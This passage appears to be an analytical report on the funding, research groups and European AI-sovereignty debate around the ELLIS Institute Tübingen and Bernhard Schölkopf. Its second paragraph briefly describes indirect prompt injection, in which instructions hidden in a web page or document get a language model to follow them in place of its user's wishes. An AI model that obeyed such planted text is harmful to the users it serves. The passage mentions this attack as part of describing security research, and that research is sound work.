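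Three of the 13 groups work on AI safety, a large share for an institute with such a general mission. Andriushchenko's group studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It focuses on agents, language models that carry out tasks on their own, but also tests the most advanced models and informs the public about their risks. In 2025 Andriushchenko co-wrote a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate a computer, which ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025* lists among the network's joint publications.

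Abdelnabi works on the security of agents. One of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a language model that reads the text for a user follows them. Geiping investigates whether technical solutions to safety and security problems are feasible at all.

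### A third of the budget, or more

The open letter suggested about 100 million euros of infrastructure for each lab and a yearly budget rising to 30 million. Hector's gift averages at most 10 million a year, a third of that final budget. If the state's 25 million also covers ten years, which the announcements don't specify, the two together average at most 12.5 million a year, or about 42 per cent of the 30 million. Divided among 13 groups, that is just under 1 million euros per group each year.

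The comparison leaves out a lot, most of it in the institute's favour:

- **Buildings.** The state cleared 180 million euros for several new buildings on the Tübingen campus, and one of them is to house the institute among other users. The institute's share of this sum would count towards the letter's 100 million for infrastructure.
- **Posts at partner institutions.** Macke is a professor at the University of Tübingen and Hutter at Freiburg, and Schölkopf's department belongs to the Max Planck Society.
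- **Research grants**, which group leaders can win on top of their budgets.
- **The neighbours.** The Tübingen AI Center has permanent government funding. It has 25 groups with more than 300 scientists, by the count in the Tübingen AI Center's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists*, though these include people from the institute.

Counting all this, machine learning research in Tübingen may well be as large as one of the labs the signatories imagined, but much of it was there before Hector gave anything. The letter's figures date from 2018, and prices have risen since, so the institute's own budget falls somewhat further short of them than it appears to.

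Neither budget would be enough to compete with the big companies on the largest models. Schölkopf told Droesser in 2023 that a university or even a Max Planck institute lacked the computing power to build a large language model from scratch. Olschowski's promise is therefore plausible for recruiting, where freedom and a good package can win over a researcher, but much less plausible for research that needs a company's data centres.

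### What one donor can and cannot do

A single foundation has provided 100 million of the 125 million euros for the ELLIS institute in Tübingen, although governments were supposed to pay for ELLIS because only they could set up a permanent international laboratory. The institute calls the gift an "endowment", which usually means capital that an institution invests and keeps, but the foundation is paying out the whole sum over ten years. This allows a much bigger institute now, since 100 million euros invested at 4 per cent would yield only 4 million a year, but the money will run out in the early 2030s. If the first fellows got a second six-year term in 2029, the gift would run out before the term ended.

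At the ceremony in 2022, the university's rector, Bernd Engler, argued that Hector's earlier institute in Tübingen had "proved that additional private funding can decisively advance public research". The new institute supports his argument in one way, because the private funding came quickly. Hector made his pledge less than three years after the open letter, when no government had yet paid for an ELLIS Institute. Mendler-Dünner also values the freedom to do research that does not immediately create economic value, which partly answers the protesters' fear that companies would set the agenda.

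However, the important word in Engler's sentence is "additional". Private money works well in Tübingen because the state and the Max Planck Society had already paid for buildings, professors and a doctoral school. A region without these could not build the same institute with the same gift. A European plan also cannot depend on each country having a rich founder who knows and trusts a leading researcher there.

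The institute has since raised more private money. Another Hector foundation gave 6.2 million euros for projects on AI in schools, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI + Hector Education Future Fund*. In May 2026 the institute and Kyutai, a non-profit AI lab in Paris, launched KE:SAI, a joint lab for robotics and self-driving cars, which Schölkopf co-founded. Kyutai is providing the initial funding, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI*. Kyutai's first backers were the French companies iliad and CMA CGM, and the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

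### The second institute

The ELLIS Institute Finland, which opened on 17 November 2025 and is the only other ELLIS Institute so far, has a different mix of public and private money. The Finnish education ministry committed 10 million euros a year from 2025 to 2028 and 6 million for the launch, according to Aalto University's *Finland is strongly investing in AI and establishing an ELLIS Institute*. The foundation of Peter Sarlin, who co-founded the company Silo AI, promised another 10 million for professorships. Taxpayers thus provide about 82 per cent of the announced money, almost exactly the reverse of the split in Tübingen.

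The Finnish institute grew out of the ELLIS unit in Helsinki, and its principal investigators also hold professorships at Finnish universities. Ten researchers joined in the first year, according to Aalto University's *Give for the future*. They can use LUMI, one of Europe's large public supercomputers, which Schölkopf praised as essential infrastructure in ELLIS's opening announcement (2025).

Finland's example shows that a government will fund an ELLIS Institute, but not that it will do so permanently. The ministry has committed to four years of funding, compared with Hector's ten.

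Other countries have so far preferred ELLIS units, which are cheaper than full institutes. ELLIS admitted five more units on 29 October 2026, including the first in Ireland and Norway, bringing the total to 49. It still urges governments to pay for full institutes, and an appeal in 2026 named the existing ones as a model. Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen, who succeeded Schölkopf as ELLIS president in 2025, has also made fundraising a priority for the network itself, which has so far relied heavily on volunteers.

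## Schölkopf's view of Europe's role and of AI sovereignty

Schölkopf wants Europe to do AI research at the highest level, to share its models openly, and to offer researchers a mix of universities, company labs and start-ups. Other supporters of European AI often appeal to AI sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to develop and run AI without depending on suppliers it does not control. It is less clear how much sovereignty Schölkopf thinks Europe needs. His most detailed known remarks on the subject date from 2023. In 2026 he co-founded an open-science lab and, according to one press report, signed an open letter that calls for far more than research.

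### Open societies and European values

When ELLIS was founded in 2018, Schölkopf said research should happen in Europe's open societies. In September 2020 he also spoke about its results, saying in Cyber Valley's announcement that the new ELLIS units would help Europe compete with the United States and China and lay a foundation for AI "in line with the values of open European societies". In July 2023 he wanted research "embedded in the culture of Europe and anchored in European values", according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*.

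He didn't say on these occasions which values he meant, or how a lab's location would get them into a product. A link is plausible, because local laws and habits influence what data researchers train a model on, what they test it for and what they publish. But a researcher in Tübingen who publishes a method has no control over what a company in California builds with it. If Europeans then use the Californian product, the company's values matter more than the researcher's. The argument from values therefore supports European models and companies at least as strongly as it supports European research.

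The word "sovereignty" mostly comes from the people and organisations around Schölkopf. ELLIS says it aims to secure Europe's sovereignty in AI through a laboratory with many sites. Cyber Valley used the word in its 2020 announcement, but not in the passage that quotes Schölkopf. Minister-President Özdemir spoke of "digital sovereignty" when the robotics lab KE:SAI opened in May 2026. Schölkopf doesn't seem to object to the term, since in 2023 he supported an open letter in which sovereignty was one of the main arguments.

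### The AI Act and open models

That letter was about the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. LAION, a German non-profit that works on open AI models and datasets, sent it to about nine members of the European Parliament on 28 April 2023, and both Schölkopf and ELLIS backed it. The signatories objected to the draft's new category of "general purpose AI", which they considered so vague that it could cover most existing systems. They did not oppose regulation in general and welcomed strict rules for social scoring and facial recognition, but they feared that heavy rules would leave European companies as mere customers of American models, dependent on the goodwill of firms in other jurisdictions.

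Schölkopf's argument, as Hahn reports it in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, was narrower. He said that public research makes it possible to control AI and prevent harmful uses, and that one-size-fits-all rules that hinder open-source models also hinder transparency and security. He also complained that many groups were wasting energy by training models on similar data because nobody had made the existing models available.

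Openness has its own risks. Hahn mentioned Log4j, a free software component known for a serious security flaw, and projects that collapse when their few maintainers give up. Nobody can recall an AI model after its release, even from people who strip out its safeguards. Schölkopf's case for openness is therefore strongest for research, since outsiders can learn only so much about a model they can access only through a company's interface, and weaker for the most powerful models, which could do the most damage if misused. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, similarly exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

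In the same interview Schölkopf called the debate about AI too heated. He said that terms such as "god-like AI" and artificial general intelligence did not help anyone understand what was at stake. Most large models, he said, were still transformers, a design about five years old, and what mattered was the size and variety of their training data. Models have become much more capable since then, so these remarks are a poor guide to his current views. In 2026 the UN General Assembly elected him to a new 40-member scientific panel that assesses the opportunities and risks of AI worldwide, as MPI-IS's *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI Scientific Panel* reported.

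### What Europe should not copy

At the end of 2023, Droesser asked Schölkopf whether Europe stood any chance against the few American companies that could afford to train large language models. Schölkopf saw three options. Researchers could train a model from scratch, though he thought public institutes lacked the computing power. They could also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular problem, or use a model from OpenAI or Google through its interface. He then said that "we should not just chase after the Americans" and should make sure that innovation happens in Europe as well.

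The interview's headline left out the word "just". With that word, the sentence still allows for large European models, as long as Europe does something else too. The difference matters because both options within reach of a public institute leave it dependent on others. It can fine-tune a model only if someone has released a good one, and a company can raise the price of its interface or close it.

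Schölkopf's research interests suggest what Europe should do instead of chasing, though he didn't spell it out. He told Droesser that people can recognise a cat after a few examples because they already know about dogs and how animals look from different angles, while neural networks start from scratch for every problem. Nobody had really worked out how to make computers learn like people. Methods that reuse knowledge would need less data and probably less computing power, which Europe lacks.

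KE:SAI is trying this approach. Its founders want to develop compact models of the physical world so that robots can learn mostly in simulation. Their first goal is fully open self-driving software that performs as well as the best existing systems. Schölkopf said at the launch that he expected "scalable, open-source breakthroughs in world modeling", the ELLIS Institute Tübingen reported. He had been on the scientific committee of KE:SAI's funder, Kyutai, since Kyutai launched in 2023, according to Cyber Valley's *Launch of Europe’s independent AI research lab*.

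Efficient methods also help Europe's competitors. If researchers in Tübingen publish a way to train a model with a tenth of the data, an American company can use it too, on far more chips. Europe would gain most in fields where it has an advantage that others cannot copy. KE:SAI's founders cite the continent's large car makers and other manufacturers as one such advantage, because they could put the research to use quickly.

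### Three meanings of sovereignty

People who call for AI sovereignty can mean that Europe should have its own researchers, its own models and companies, or its own chips and data centres. Europe could have any of these without the others, and Schölkopf's institutions help much more with researchers than with the rest.

| Europe should have | What Schölkopf's institutions contribute | What the 2026 letter's signatories want |
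|---|---|---|
| the researchers | doctoral programmes, fellowships, the groups at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen | flagship AI institutes, more freedom to compete for top people |
| the models and companies | Cyber Valley's start-up network, KE:SAI's open software | simpler rules, private savings for growing companies, public contracts, open data |
| the chips and data centres | computers for their own research, but no chip production and no data centres on the scale of the big companies | dedicated AI money in the EU budget, guaranteed computing power for the institutes |

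Tübingen also does some work on models. The Tübingen AI Center (2026) announced the first results of a project on open-source language models in February 2026. But the region's strength is still its people and their research papers.

Schölkopf has consistently treated American companies as part of this environment. He told Droesser that many of the best graduates now want to work in top industrial labs, so a region needs such labs, alongside academic research and start-ups, to be attractive. He took the same view of American labs in 2018. His view makes sense if sovereignty means having researchers nearby, but much less sense if it means controlling what they produce.

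### The 2026 open letter

The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) calls for all three kinds of sovereignty. The letter is dated 15 October 2026 and addressed to the leaders of all 27 EU countries and the heads of the European Council and the European Commission. The signatories gave it to the press on 18 November, and Stanciuc (2026) reported on it that day in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*. The group takes its name from a plan to include one entrepreneur and one scientist from each member state, but it ended up with 59 signatories, 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists.

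Schölkopf was one of the 59, according to ioplus' *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). So were LeCun, the economist and Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, and Sepp Hochreiter, another founder of ELLIS. The organisers invited each person individually and have closed the list.

The signatories make five demands:

1. Simpler rules. The EU should turn its review of digital law into binding cuts, let a company incorporate once under a single set of rules for all member states, and harmonise the treatment of employee stock options.
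2. Help for growing companies. Pension funds and insurers should put savings into European scale-ups, governments should buy European technology, and researchers and start-ups should get wider access to data.
3. Dedicated money for AI in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". Until then, EU institutions should spend their IT budgets on European AI providers.
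4. Flagship AI institutes that the EU and its member states fund jointly and durably. They should be independent, with scientific excellence as the guiding principle and guaranteed access to computing power.
5. A permanent strategy with published targets for investment, computing power, talent and adoption, which heads of government would review every year.

Under the fourth demand, the signatories want the new institutes to follow "models that have already proven themselves in Europe, such as the ELLIS Institutes". Schölkopf directs one of only two such institutes, so he has an obvious interest in this recommendation. It is also early to call the model proven, because a full generation of fellows has not yet passed through either institute, and neither relies on the joint EU and national funding that the signatories propose. The evidence so far supports the more modest claim that a new institute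 with good conditions can quickly recruit strong researchers.

Some of the letter fits Schölkopf's earlier statements. He already opposed one-size-fits-all regulation in 2023, and he has always wanted better jobs for top researchers. But the signatories also complain that Europe's best minds "too often" do their best work for foreign companies. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his welcoming American labs in 2018 or working part-time at Amazon until 2023. He may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted a sentence he would not have written. People who sign a letter with 58 others rarely agree with every line, so this one should not be taken as his own view.

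### The gap in computing and money

The EU had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and the United States about 72 per cent, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI quoted in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026). If the estimates count chips by location, they probably overstate how much capacity Europe controls, because American companies own many of the data centres there. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer write in a submission to a ministry consultation that Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world total and is adding capacity less ambitiously than other countries.

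The gap is likely to grow. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The54, while the EU has set aside tens of billions of euros for its AI Gigafactories, a programme of large data centres. Mistral, the French company that leads Europe in language models, announced investments of about 2 billion dollars in September 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is at most about a hundredth of the American spending for 2026.

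Public money cannot close a gap of this size. The European Commission proposed 175 billion euros for the EU's 2028–2034 research programme, and in October 2026 the Irish presidency of the Council suggested cutting this to about 158 billion. By mid-November, 72 Nobel laureates had signed an appeal for at least 200 billion, published in the Initiative for Science in Europe's *Nobel laureates call on European leaders to safeguard the future* (2026). Even that would have to cover all fields of science for seven years, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in one year.

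The 59 signatories seem aware of this. "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets," they write, and they want public money that attracts several times as much private investment. But they name no sum, so governments could claim to have met the demand with almost any new spending. The outcome would depend mostly on private investors, who will pay for European data centres only if they expect enough customers.

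### One centre or several

Europe could at least pool the resources it has. According to Kostanic's headline, Europe has 35 national language models and none of them is competitive. Piotr Sankowski, a Warsaw computer scientist who helped start the 2026 letter, told her that national silos and duplicated research networks were holding Europe back. Schölkopf made a similar complaint in 2023 about groups repeating each other's training runs. A critic of duplicated networks might also ask why Europe needs both ELLIS and CAIRNE.

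LAION's scientific director, Jenia Jitsev, gave Hahn a technical argument for concentrating the hardware in one place. When a large model is trained, thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and have to exchange results before each new step. The exchange is very fast inside one machine, but chips at distant sites spend much of their time waiting. According to estimates in Hahn's article, training GPT-4 took several weeks on about 25,000 chips and would have taken at least ten times as long on five separate machines with 5,000 chips each. Google has since trained models across several data centres, but it did so over its own very fast network. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann estimated that a machine with 25,000 chips would cost around 2 billion euros and thought that Europe should aim for 100,000 chips.

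Schölkopf agreed that any site would need a "critical mass", but he doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on one location. He also worried that a single project could occupy the only machine for months. He therefore wanted several clusters the size of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. ELLIS also preferred several research sites to one.

His objections are good if the aim is to give many research groups access to computing power. They are less convincing if Europe wants to train a model that can compete with the best, because that takes one very large machine rather than several medium-sized ones. Slow agreement is also a problem for ELLIS's own plan for an intergovernmental laboratory.

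At a meeting in Bologna, the physics Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Pierluigi Contucci called for a central institute in *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (2025). Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were among the first to sign. A year later, LeCun also signed the letter that praises the ELLIS Institutes. He evidently sees no conflict between a European centre and a set of strong institutes, but the two would compete for the same money and people.

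A more ambitious group wants Germany to have its own frontier models, meaning models as good as the best in the world. The *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap*, from the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, describes how lacking such models makes the country dependent and argues that it could be among the leading AI nations by 2030. It puts the cost of training one large model at between 30 million and several hundred million euros. Hector's 100 million euros would pay for up to three of the cheapest runs, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to keep training new models, pay for many failed experiments and run the finished models for millions of users.

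### Specialising instead of catching up

Other researchers would rather Europe competed where the American lead matters less. On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation with the American chip maker Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more AI hardware to Germany. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments of the plan that five researchers, including CAIRNE's co-founder Holger Hoos, made before the announcement. Overall, they considered the deal sensible but no replacement for Europe's own hardware and software, and they thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications.

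Specialising is cheaper than building general models, and European industry has the machines, data and customers for it. But general models may improve until they match specialised ones at their own tasks. A medical or industrial application built on an American model would also still stop working if the supplier cut off access.

Hullin and Schwab (2026), who work for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, go further in *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype*. They think the greatest risk for Europe is not missing the AI bubble but "copying it late", and they want governments to set clear priorities instead of subsidising scale and speed. This is good advice if there is a bubble, but if there isn't and demand for AI computing keeps growing, Europe will have to rent capacity from the companies that built it, at their prices.

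A selective approach does not depend on a crash, however. The *Abschlussbericht* (final report) of the German Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a commission on competition and AI, defines sovereignty as the ability to act for oneself, not as isolation. On this view, Europe can buy foreign chips and models as long as it can switch suppliers or has something the suppliers need in return. Europe already has ASML, a Dutch company that is the world's largest supplier of the machines that print circuits onto chips, so the American lead in computing depends partly on European technology.

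Schölkopf's institutions have no equivalent of ASML. Their main asset is skilled researchers, who can leave, and they mostly produce papers and open software that anyone can use. KE:SAI comes closest to the specialised approach, because open self-driving software would be most useful to a region with many car makers. But the founders intend to share it with everyone, so it would give Europe bargaining power only if European companies learned to use it better than their competitors.
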